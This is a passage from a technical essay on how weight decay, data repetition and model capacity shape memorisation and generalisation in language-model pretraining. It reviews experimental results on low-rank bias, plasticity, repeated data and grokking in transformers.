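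In the simplest case, a model uses two scalar weights, a and b, only through their product w = ab. For a given positive w, a² + b² is smallest when a = b = √w, where it equals 2w, so the smallest possible value of the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is λw. Because this penalty is proportional to w rather than w², its slope is the same for small values of w as for large ones, and it can reduce small values to zero.

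For matrices, the singular values take the place of w. They measure how strongly the product acts in each of its independent directions, and the rank is the number of directions in which it acts. Kobayashi and colleagues solve a two-layer linear network exactly. With a penalty of strength λ, training reduces every singular value by λ and sets those smaller than λ to zero. If λ is 0.1 and the singular values would be 1 and 0.05 without the penalty, the network ends up with 0.9 and 0. Dropping the weak direction raises the loss by 0.00125 but lowers the penalty by 0.005, which is a clear example of the strong claim. With a single matrix instead of a product, the network would keep both directions, at 0.91 and 0.045.

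This mechanism doesn't require convergence, which makes it unusually relevant to pretraining. The two penalties become equivalent as the two matrices come into balance. In the idealised case of gradient descent with tiny steps, the imbalance is multiplied by exp(−2 × cumulative decay), so less than 2% of it remains at a cumulative decay of 2. AdamW has no such guarantee, but in the experiments the imbalance still vanished, and it vanished faster with stronger decay. The strength of the pressure is less certain. Under AdamW the effective penalty differs from λ, so λ = 0.1 does not imply that an attention layer loses all singular values below 0.1.

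Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, setting the decay for attention and feed-forward weights separately. Stronger decay on the attention weights greatly reduced the rank of both products of attention weight matrices, but hardly affected how well the models predicted test text, as measured by perplexity (e to the power of the loss).

| Decay on attention weights | Perplexity, feed-forward decay 0.1 | Perplexity, feed-forward decay 0.25 |
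|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.72 | 11.63 |
| 0.01 | 11.71 | 11.65 |
| 0.025 | 11.68 | 11.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.67 | 11.52 |
| 0.25 | 11.70 | 11.58 |

The values in the middle column differ by at most 0.05, or about 0.004 nats of loss, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. But the models at the top and bottom of that column have attention layers with clearly different structures. Someone who compared only the loss would conclude that decay on attention weights does almost nothing.

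The researchers also examined the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The query and key weights were close to balanced, and so were the value and output weights, as the theory predicts after enough decay. This suggests that there was pressure towards low rank during training, but it doesn't show how far the rank fell, since there is no Llama 2 trained without decay for comparison. The argument also doesn't apply directly to models with query-key normalisation, where the attention scores no longer depend only on the product of the query and key weights.

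### Pretraining with more decay

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest evidence that decay affects more than the loss. Plasticity here means how well a pretrained model learns from further training. Han and colleagues pretrained models with the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures at various values of λ, then fine-tuned them. The last column of the table gives the λ that led to the best average result on six sets of reasoning problems.

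| Model | Tokens per parameter | Values of λ in pretraining | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 10, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 10, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 11, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

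In every group, the λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning was above the customary 0.1 and at least as high as the λ that gave the lowest validation loss. The exact values mean little where the researchers tried only three or four. They also fine-tuned models on five language-understanding tasks and one safety task, which used a mixture of ordinary and safety-related instructions. More weight decay in pretraining helped there too, so it may affect how readily a model later learns to refuse requests.

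In three of the five groups, some models with a higher pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning than models with a lower one. The OLMo-2 models at 140 tokens per parameter are the clearest case. Their validation loss was 2.6088 at λ = 0.1, 2.6208 at λ = 0.3 and 2.7064 at λ = 1.0, but both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues took the λ = 0.1 model from an earlier project and trained the other two themselves, so the models may differ in more than weight decay.

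Strong decay lowered benchmark scores before fine-tuning. On five standard benchmarks, the same three models scored 61%, 60% and 56%. Han and colleagues write that decay doesn't seem to affect such scores, which is true of the λ = 0.3 model but hardly of the λ = 1.0 model.

A rise of 0.1 in the loss is at least as likely to come from the model losing some of what it learned earlier as from the trade-off in the strong claim. The weights are a moving average of past updates, and at λ = 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.0004, that average spans about 2,500 of the run's 100,000 steps. The model therefore loses part of what it learned before then, which raises its loss whether or not any solution is simpler than another.

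Han and colleagues also measured what changed inside the models:

- They trained simple linear classifiers on the models' activations to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Accuracy tended to rise with decay at every layer and in all five groups, which suggests that decay makes this information easier to separate.
- In the OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter, raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the query-key product. The value-output product stayed close to full rank.
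- In the same models, the gap between validation loss and training loss shrank steadily as λ rose.

The rank measurements only partly agree with those of Kobayashi and colleagues. At the usual λ = 0.1, both products were nearly full rank, as they were in the released, fully trained OLMo-2 model. Low-rank pressure exists in larger and more modern models, but at the usual weight decay it may not reduce rank much.

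The shrinking gap between loss on seen and unseen text qualifies the claim that decay has no regularising effect in one-pass training. Han and colleagues measured training loss by running the finished model on text it had already trained on. D'Angelo and colleagues call the gap close to zero, but a gap that small can still depend on λ. It is less clear how to interpret this dependence, because anything that makes a model forget old updates faster will also reduce its advantage on old examples.

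### Regularisation or effective learning rate

The two groups of results are compatible. D'Angelo and colleagues matched loss curves but didn't compare the rank of the attention layers, the separability of the activations or the results after fine-tuning, where the other studies found differences at nearly equal loss. Their control also matched the ratio of learning rate to weight norm only for the model as a whole, so individual layers could still have changed at different relative speeds. It is unknown whether the matched models reached the same solution.

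But Han and colleagues don't show that decay acts as a regulariser either. They call the effect on plasticity causal, because their experiments changed only λ, and describe the changes inside the models as correlated with it. These descriptions are fair, but changing λ also changes the effective learning rate, and the benefit could come entirely from that.

One check used nine OLMo-2 models, pretrained with every combination of three learning rates η (0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0008) and three weight decay values λ (0.1, 0.6 and 1.0). More decay gave better results after fine-tuning at every learning rate, so the effect isn't peculiar to one learning rate. But the check doesn't separate the effect of stronger decay from the effect of scale-invariant weights turning faster, because their turning speed depends on ηλ. This product is at most 0.00008 in the three runs with λ = 0.1 and at least 0.00012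 in the other six. Every model with stronger decay therefore also had a higher turning speed than every model with λ = 0.1.

Some pairs of models in the grid allow a nearly fair test of whether weight decay does more than change the effective learning rate. A learning rate of 0.0002 with λ = 1.0 gives a product of 0.0002, and 0.0004 with λ = 0.6 gives 0.00024, so the turning speeds differ by only about 10%. If the model with λ = 1.0 were still clearly better, that would be evidence that it does. Han and colleagues don't analyse the grid this way. A stronger test would be to pretrain a model without decay, matching its effective learning rate layer by layer to that of a model with decay, and then fine-tune both.

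Models pretrained with more weight decay might also learn better in fine-tuning because they start with smaller weights, so the same learning rate changes them by a larger proportion. Han and colleagues fine-tuned four OLMo-2 models on two mathematics datasets with 27 combinations of settings each, including learning rates that differed by a factor of six. This range is larger than the expected difference in weight norms, which shrink by a factor of about three from λ = 0.1 to 1.0 if they scale as one over the square root of λ. The models with more pretraining decay still did better when each model had its own best settings, which largely rules out this explanation.

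Kobayashi and colleagues have the best case for regularisation in the strict sense, because they have a theory of what the penalty favours and why. The theory also predicts the balance between paired matrices that they found in Llama 2. But their experiments don't control for effective learning rate, and low rank doesn't by itself explain a behaviour. Anyone arguing that weight decay gave a chatbot some habit would need to show that the model needs fewer or weaker directions in its attention layers to have the habit than to lack it. None of these studies tests this.

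### Weight decay with Muon

Several recent pretraining runs use the Muon optimiser instead of AdamW for most of their weights. AdamW normalises the update for each weight separately, while Muon takes the running average of the gradients for a whole matrix and adjusts it so that it acts equally strongly in every direction. Developers still use weight decay with Muon. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the developers of Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, added AdamW's form of weight decay to Muon when they scaled it up. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses a constant weight decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1 to train models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for any one token.

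The same λ constrains different quantities in the two optimisers, though. AdamW with decay limits the size of each weight, while Muon with decay, by the same arithmetic, limits the largest singular value of each matrix to 1/λ times whatever factor rescales the update. Removing small singular values doesn't help a matrix meet that limit, so the low-rank result for squared norms may not carry over to models trained with Muon.

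Weight decay seems to help Muon mostly by controlling the size of the weights. In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) note that without decay, the largest singular values drift upward during training. They modified Muon to control the length of each row of a matrix directly. In models of 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters, this stopped the drift, improved predictions and made the results less sensitive to weight decay. If another way of controlling size can replace part of what decay does, that part probably didn't depend on a preference for simple functions. This agrees with what D’Angelo and colleagues found for AdamW.

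*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) argues that if weight decay mainly serves to control training dynamics, there is little reason to pull the weights towards zero with a constant coefficient. Researchers have reported large gains from replacing the constant coefficient in Muon with scaled weight decay. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison on very small models, with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. When both methods used the same learning rate and decay coefficient, scaled decay was ahead by 0.035 bits per byte of text. After she tuned the product of learning rate and decay coefficient for each method, the lead fell to 0.0026, so about 90% of the apparent benefit had come from poorly chosen settings.

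## Data seen once and data repeated

The toy explanation of grokking depends on repeated data, because memorising an example helps only if that example, or a near copy, appears again. In pretraining, most passages appear only once, so only the generalising circuit improves the training objective, and training favours it even without a regulariser.

### What one pass rewards

The expected loss is the average over every example x that the data source could produce:

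L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x)]

In one-pass training, the weights at each step depend only on earlier examples, so each new example is independent of them. Its gradient is noisy but is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L, meaning that the two are equal on average. When an example is repeated, its gradient is no longer unbiased, because the weights have already adapted to that example. Training then follows the gradient of the loss on the training set, which a network can reduce by memorising those examples without improving on any others.

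Even when no data is repeated, each update makes the current training example more probable. Training on a sentence that contains somebody's phone number raises the probability of that number and also slightly improves the model's grammar. The next sentences contain other numbers but the same grammar, so the improvements to grammar add up while the changes specific to each number mostly cancel. If the same sentences are repeated, the changes specific to each number add up too.

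Suppose a ten-token string, such as an obscure address, appears in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. A model using only general knowledge of language predicts it with a loss of 2 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. Suppose, generously, that the model stores the string perfectly the first time and has zero loss on every later appearance.

| Appearances in the corpus | Appearances that benefit | Total loss saved | Saving per token of the corpus |
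|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 180 nats | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ nats |
| 1,000 | 999 | 19,980 nats | 1 × 10⁻⁸ nats |

In modular addition, memorising the answer to one of the 3,800 training pairs instead of guessing it lowers the average training loss by about 0.001 nats. This is roughly 100,000 times the reduction from memorising the string that appears 1,000 times.

Weight decay does affect how long such memories last. Over OLMo-1B's full schedule of 477,000 steps, a string that appears 1,000 times at even intervals appears once every 477 steps. A weight trained only by this string shrinks by about 1% between appearances. If the string appears only ten times, the weight shrinks by about 65% between appearances. Updates from other text may well erase the memory sooner, so decay is at most a secondary reason why models forget rare strings.

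### Ties that fresh data leaves

Fresh data can't separate two rules that agree on everything the data source produces. If every question about medicines in the corpus is in English, a model that answers such questions in any language has the same expected loss as one that answers them only in English, however many new documents are added. A regulariser or an implicit bias can still determine which rule is learned, as it did for the classifier trained on blue and red shapes.

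Some rules have slightly different expected losses but fit the training data equally well. If two rules disagree only in a situation that arises once in 10 trillion tokens, a run of 2 trillion tokens will probably not contain an example that tells them apart.

These ties differ from the one in modular addition, where the lookup table and the trigonometric algorithm give different answers for ordinary pairs missing from the training set, so fresh pairs would soon separate them. Fresh data can't break the tie involving the hypothetical planner, because its preferences matter only outside training.

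### Noise in a single pass

One possible source of bias is the noise from estimating the gradient on a small batch of examples. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared small and large batches for two image classifiers and for GPT-2 small on web text. They trained each network both on a stream of fresh data and on a small repeated subset, which for GPT-2 was about 100 million tokens. They measured progress per step, which ignores the extra computation large batches need.

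On repeated data, networks trained with large batches learned faster at first but then got stuck at a higher loss than those trained with small batches, because the noise from small batches acted as a regulariser. On fresh data, the large-batch networks stayed ahead throughout.

Small batches might still have led the model to a different solution with a worse loss. To check, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2 with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps and then switched to 512. The loss fell sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each next token. After the switch, the model differed from a large-batch model with the same loss about as much as two large-batch models with different random seeds differed from each other. The noise from small batches seems to have slowed training without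 leading the model to a different solution.

The comparison used ordinary held-out text, where tied rules give the same predictions, so it can't show whether noise affects the choice between them. It also doesn't rule out the slow drift towards flatter solutions that Liu, Xie and colleagues described, because the GPT-2 runs lasted only about 4,800 steps and ended far from the lowest possible loss.

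Regularisers can still help when a model makes only one pass over its data. The GPT-2 runs had no weight decay, but Vyas and colleagues found that a little weight decay lowered the test loss of a classifier trained on fresh data from a set of 5 million synthetic images. They cite this as evidence that regularisation can matter even when there is no gap between training and test performance. The GPT-2 results of D'Angelo and colleagues also support this.

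### How much a model can store

A model may also generalise because it lacks the capacity to memorise its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure this capacity in bits. They separate what a model stores about its particular training set, which they call unintended memorisation, from what it has learned about the source of the data. They estimate unintended memorisation by compression. The higher the probability a model assigns to a passage, the fewer bits are needed to encode it, and the bits saved compared with a good reference model count as memorised.

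One experiment measured how much small transformers can memorise by training them on random sequences, which contain nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights in 32-bit rather than 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

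Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter on random labels in its own family of transformers.

These figures describe what a model can store after heavy repetition. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so even with a dataset of 8 million sequences, the model saw each one about 256 times. That was too few for the model they followed in detail to store as much as it could. It stored about 2 million bits of the largest dataset, compared with about 3.6 million bits of smaller ones. A model that sees each sequence once should store far less.

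They then repeated the experiment on real text. Held-out loss got worse as the dataset grew towards the limit of what the model could memorise, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded that limit. They suggest that a model which can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing is generalisation. They call this the start of "grokking", though the plots mainly compare datasets of different sizes rather than stages of one run.

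Pretraining data far exceeds this limit. At a loss of 2 nats, each token carries about 2.9 bits that the model can't predict, so the model reaches capacity at little more than one unique token per parameter. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the same loss, that text contains about 1,500 times as much unpredictable information as the model could store.

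The capacity limit and the critical dataset size both predict that more data leads to generalisation, but for different reasons. A model that has reached its capacity limit cannot memorise any more, so it can lower its training loss only by finding regularities. This should happen even without weight decay, and doubling the number of parameters should roughly double the amount of data it takes to reach the limit. The critical dataset size is the point where memorising and generalising need equally large weights for the same output. Above it, the network could still go on memorising, so it generalises only if something penalises the larger weights that memorising needs.

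Limited capacity can't explain grokking in modular addition, because the network memorises every training pair before it generalises. The answers to all 12,769 pairs contain about 87,000 bits. If each parameter stores 0.78 bits, a network with around 110,000 parameters could store them all. In pretraining, by contrast, no current model could memorise the whole corpus, even if training favoured memorisation.

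### Duplicates and rare facts

A single pass over a corpus can still include repeated passages. Morris and colleagues used web text from FineWeb, which had already been carefully deduplicated, but when they cut it into sequences of 64 tokens, 1–2% were still duplicates. Licences, quotations and boilerplate can appear thousands of times.

Facts also recur in different words. No general rule predicts where a minor politician was born, so a model that predicts the birthplace correctly must have stored it. Training favours memorising such a fact if it appears often enough, but the number of repetitions needed may be high. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 epochs.

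Repeating a small part of the data can also damage general abilities. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset that was repeated many times. When the subset was 0.1% of the data and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a normal model half its size. Far fewer or far more repeats did much less harm when the repeated share stayed at 10%.

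They explain this with simple arithmetic. The 800-million-parameter model normally has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half its size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated text perfectly but gets as bad as the smaller one at everything else, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the damage lowers the training loss. On these figures, the exchange lowers the loss whenever repeated text makes up more than about 9% of training. The training loss alone explains why the model would do worse on new text, though someone who saw only the test results might suspect a regulariser.

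The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range the model can memorise the repeated text, but uses much of its capacity to do so. They think a large subset seen a few times is too hard to memorise, while a tiny one seen thousands of times needs little capacity.

The drop in performance is surprisingly large. The repeated subset had 100 million tokens, or about 290 million bits at 2 nats per token. Storing that at 3.6 bits per parameter should take about 80 million parameters, yet the model performed as if it had lost 400 million. A hundred passes may be too few for a model to store text that compactly, or the memorised text may interfere with other circuits.

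The same loss figures give a rough estimate of how often the ten-token string must appear before storing it lowers the overall loss. Going from 400 to 800 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per added parameter. The string contains 29 bits and so takes up about eight parameters, which would otherwise lower the loss by about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Storing the string lowers the loss by more than this if it appears more than about 400 times, so ten appearances are too few and 1,000 are enough. The threshold would be lower for larger models, where each additional parameter helps less.

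Repeated data harmed some general circuits much more than it harmed the average loss. Hernandez and colleagues put the same paragraph from a novel in the input 11 times and measured how well models could continue it. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied as badly as models a third of their size trained without repeats, while their overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. Repeated data also weakened induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. A one-layer model trained with 10% repeated data gave a probability below 4% to completing "Pot" as "Potters", even late in a paragraph that had already used the name several times. The same model trained on unique data gave a probability over 97%.

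In Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, memorising circuits competed with generalising circuits in a language model and prevailed. The researchers didn't vary weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show whether stronger decay would have protected the copying circuits.

### Repeating the whole dataset

Repeating a whole dataset a few times does much less harm than repeating a small part of it many times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They trained one model of the largest size on 178 billion unique tokens and another on four passes over 44 billion. The second model's final validation loss was only 0.5% higher.

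They fitted a formula for how much fresh text repeated text is worth. If a run has U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, its effective amount of data is

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Under this formula, four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the formula overestimates the value of repetition in very long runs, because their models eventually overfitted and the loss rose again, for example at 44 passes.

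Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to get the most out of a small dataset when computation is unlimited. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With λ at the usual 0.1, too many passes or too many parameters raised the validation loss, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each model, every increase in size lowered the loss, and the best λ was 8 to 32 times the usual value.

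Part of that difference comes from the length of the runs. Each step used 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a pass took 800 steps. The best run with 300 million parameters and λ = 0.1 had a cumulative decay of about 0.3, which would shrink a weight that receives no gradient to 73% of its starting value. It is fairer to compare these runs with the rule Bergsma and colleagues found for one-pass training, that the best cumulative decay grows with the square root of tokens per parameter. The table applies their rule to the same runs, counting repeated tokens and going below the range they tested. The last column divides each model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, by the information in the 200 million tokens, at about 5 bits per token.

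| Parameters | Passes | Best λ | Cumulative decay | One-pass rule | Capacity relative to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 15 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 31 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 5 |

The best cumulative decay is between 6 and 19 times the value given by the one-pass rule. These figures are rough, partly because Kim and colleagues changed λ in steps of two and the learning rate in steps of about three, but the gap is too large for short runs alone to explain. Training on repeated data seems to require much more weight decay.

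The number of passes over the data doesn't determine how much weight decay (λ) works best. The two smallest models both made 16 passes, but the best λ for the larger one was twice as high. Across datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, the best λ rose with the size of the model, fell with the amount of text, and stayed near 0.8 when the two grew together. This fits the idea that weight decay becomes important when a model has enough capacity to memorise its data.

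Adding new text reduces the need for a large λ. Kim and colleagues mixed the 200 million real tokens with text generated by other models, using three to nine times as much generated text as repeated real text. The best λ for a 300-million-parameter model then returned to 0.1. Those runs were much longer, so their cumulative decay was still about 8 to 19, assuming the same batch size. That is roughly two to four times the value from the one-pass rule, compared with 18 times for the same size of model trained on real text alone.

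Repetition doesn't always make weight decay useful. Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the text helped a little, but extra weight decay didn't.

These experiments are the best evidence that weight decay can act as a traditional regulariser in language-model pretraining, by reducing overfitting. Kim and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, which makes it harder to attribute the whole benefit to a change in effective learning rate, but they didn't run the matched control that D'Angelo and colleagues used. They also didn't examine the circuits inside the models, so weight decay may have lowered validation loss by favouring general circuits over memorised text, or only by weakening the memorised text.

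Chance also affects what a model learns from repeated data. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of three 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The averaged outputs had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They cite a theory that each model learns only some of the useful features, and that the random seed determines which. If so, the seed alone may explain a habit that appears in one model.

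### Repetition in recent pretraining

Developers are moving away from single-epoch training as high-quality text becomes scarce, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). The paper treats four epochs as a widely cited limit, but notes that Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that small German models kept improving well beyond four epochs on a carefully filtered subset, and did better than models still training on new but less carefully filtered text.

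*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a larger example. The developers trained two models, the bigger one with about 20 billion parameters, for four epochs on 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. They chose to repeat the data because they had found that repeating good text can work better than a single pass over a larger and worse corpus. One model family can't show how common such deliberate repetition is.

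Some methods also make the repeats less exact. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* recommends cutting and joining the documents differently in each epoch, so that the same text appears in different contexts. It also recommends applying weight decay to the embeddings, which Olmo 3's developers did not do. Its experiments cover only dense models trained with AdamW on one heavily filtered corpus.

Four epochs is far fewer than the roughly 10,000 that the modular addition network took to generalise. At 2 nats per token, the 570 billion tokens in the Loopie run contain over 20 times as much information as a 20-billion-parameter model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. Such a model can memorise passages that appear unusually often, but not the whole corpus. The closest match to the toy setting is a small, high-quality subset that a large model sees many times within a longer run, and none of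 these studies varied weight decay in such a run.

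## Searches for grokking in larger models and in pretraining

Pretraining differs from the modular addition runs in many ways, so most researchers who looked for grokking elsewhere changed only part of the toy set-up. The smallest change is to replace the addition table with real data while keeping the small network, the small training set and the many passes over it.

### Large starting weights

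The image, text and molecule networks in *Omnigrok* didn't grok with standard starting weights. *Omnigrok* produced delayed generalisation by cutting the training sets, from 60,000 pictures to 1,000 for handwritten digits, and multiplying the starting weights by a constant.

Their explanation is about the weight norm. A network can fit a small training set at almost any norm above a certain level, but it does well on new examples only in a limited range of norms. If it starts far above that range, it quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and the network moves towards the range only as fast as weight decay shrinks its weights. With AdamW, the number of steps is about

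t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

where w₀ is the starting norm and w_c is the norm at which the network generalises. If the starting weights are ten times too large, the cumulative decay has to reach ln 10, or about 2.3, and halving λ doubles the wait.

For modular addition, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/λ over about two orders of magnitude. For the digits, the formula held for λ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the digit networks generalised sooner than the formula predicts, and the molecule network grokked with no weight decay at all, so an implicit bias must also have contributed. Starting with smaller weights and holding their norm constant nearly removed the delay in modular addition.

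The effect on text was mild. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews from IMDb, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted them within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps, without a sharp jump. With the full set of reviews, training and test loss depended on the weight norm in much the same way, so large starting weights couldn't separate the two losses. The researchers also reported seeing no clear signs of grokking in large language models.

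Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, applied the same method to transformers. Their "language models" are mostly single-layer networks that classify reviews as positive or negative rather than predicting the next token. The researchers multiplied the starting weights by 10 and trained on about 21,000 IMDb reviews with λ = 0.01. The network fitted the training reviews by about step 20,000, but its test accuracy stayed at chance until about step 350,000 and then jumped to 87%.

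With their learning rate of 0.001, the cumulative decay at the jump was 3.5. Shrinking the weights by a factor of ten takes a cumulative decay of 2.3, or 230,000 steps, so weight decay was strong enough to account for most of the delay. But the weights needed that much shrinking only because the researchers had enlarged them. Their network also follows the design of BERT, which has normalisation layers, so the enlarged weights would change direction more slowly at each step, which may explain some of the delay.

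Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest training set with which a network reaches its final test accuracy. Varma and colleagues instead define it by comparing the efficiency of two circuits. When Zhu and colleagues used 10% of the 352,000 training examples in the larger Yelp collection of reviews, test accuracy rose later than training accuracy. With larger shares, the two rose together.

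Wider and deeper networks needed more data to reach the same accuracy. Limited capacity doesn't explain this. It would make smaller networks generalise sooner only if they ran out of room to memorise, and every network could have memorised all the labels. The labels of 21,000 reviews contain at most 21,000 bits, while even the narrowest network had about 480,000 parameters in its token embeddings alone, enough to store some 370,000 bits at 0.78 bits per parameter.

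Zhu and colleagues suspect that grokking also happens in large language models but goes by too fast to notice, and they compare their settings to a magnifying glass. But the settings are at least as likely to have created the delay in generalisation as to have magnified it. Networks with ordinary starting weights and plenty of data showed no delay, and the delay in the other networks was about as long as enlarging the starting weights should cause. Zhu and colleagues also doubt that weaker weight decay and smaller datasets would slow a large model enough to reveal grokking.

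### Whether the norm has to fall

Golechha (2024) challenged the link between grokking and the weight norm. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Golechha found grokking on handwritten digits and IMDb reviews outside the expected range of norms, even without weight decay and while the norm was growing, and concluded that the norm is only correlated with grokking. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues report that Golechha proposed other measures that track generalisation better, such as how few neurons are active. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) similarly reports that networks trained on modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay grokked as their norm rose.

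The main opposing evidence comes from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which tracked the norm in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a noticeable delay, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised the training data, with a median ratio of 0.42. Networks whose norm fell faster also generalised sooner.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Some networks generalise while their weight norm grows, as Prakash and Martin's digit network also did, so a falling norm isn't necessary for generalisation. Runs with weight decay can't show that it is necessary, because once a network fits its training data, decay shrinks the weights whether or not the network is about to generalise. The link between how fast the norm falls and when the network generalises only supports the familiar result that weight decay can speed up grokking.

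Depth alone does not prevent grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) describes grokking in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and attributes it to weight decay. The task was designed to produce grokking.

### Facts in two steps

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, produced grokking without enlarging the starting weights. They trained an eight-layer transformer based on GPT-2's design, using AdamW with weight decay λ = 0.1, the usual value for language models. As in the toy runs, the model made many passes over a fixed dataset and fit it almost perfectly.

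The network had to combine two facts without writing down the step between them. For example, it should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The actual data used invented entities. One experiment had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and the training set contained all these basic facts and about 270,000 of the two-step facts that follow from them.

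The network fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps, when it got at most 9% of the held-out two-step facts right. Its accuracy on those facts approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps, which is over 1,000 passes through the data. If the learning rate stayed constant after its warm-up, the cumulative decay was then about 7, not far below the total for OLMo-1B's full pretraining schedule. That amount of decay is therefore realistic for pretraining, though the number of passes through the data is not.

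Wang and colleagues also found that, even before grokking, the network had identified the intermediate result, Michelle, by its fifth layer, but this had little influence on its answer. During grokking, the later layers learned to use that result to look up the second fact. Until then, the network had probably memorised most of the two-step answers directly.

They explain the switch by circuit efficiency, which they estimate by counting the facts each circuit has to store. Memorising requires storing every basic fact and every two-step fact. The general circuit needs at most two copies of the basic facts, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second. If the training set has φ two-step facts for every basic fact, memorising therefore requires at least (1 + φ)/2 times as much storage, or about 4 times as much at φ = 7.2 and 9.5 times at φ = 18. At φ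 = 18 the delay almost disappeared, and the network reached 97% test accuracy before its training accuracy had levelled off.

Adding more entities without changing the ratio didn't shorten the delay, measured in passes through the data. This corrects the idea of a critical dataset size. More examples give the general circuit an advantage only if it gets them right without storing anything new, and facts about new entities have to be stored whichever circuit the model uses.

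Wang and colleagues varied weight decay and found that stronger decay made the network generalise sooner. This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 has normalisation layers, so stronger decay would also have raised the effective learning rate. They counted facts and didn't measure the norm each circuit needs, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The network's general solution also didn't extend to every fact it had learned. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the basic facts out of the two-step training examples. The network learned these facts individually but couldn't combine them, even after 2 million training steps. Its second reasoning step relies on a copy of the facts in the upper layers, and training didn't require it to store the held-out facts there. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves of the network share weights, both reasoning steps could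 use the same copy, and the network slowly learned to combine the held-out facts too.

In the ordinary transformer, regularisation favoured a solution that covered only the cases tested in training, rather than the simplest general rule. Which solution regularisation favours depends on the architecture.

### An ability that fades without a penalty

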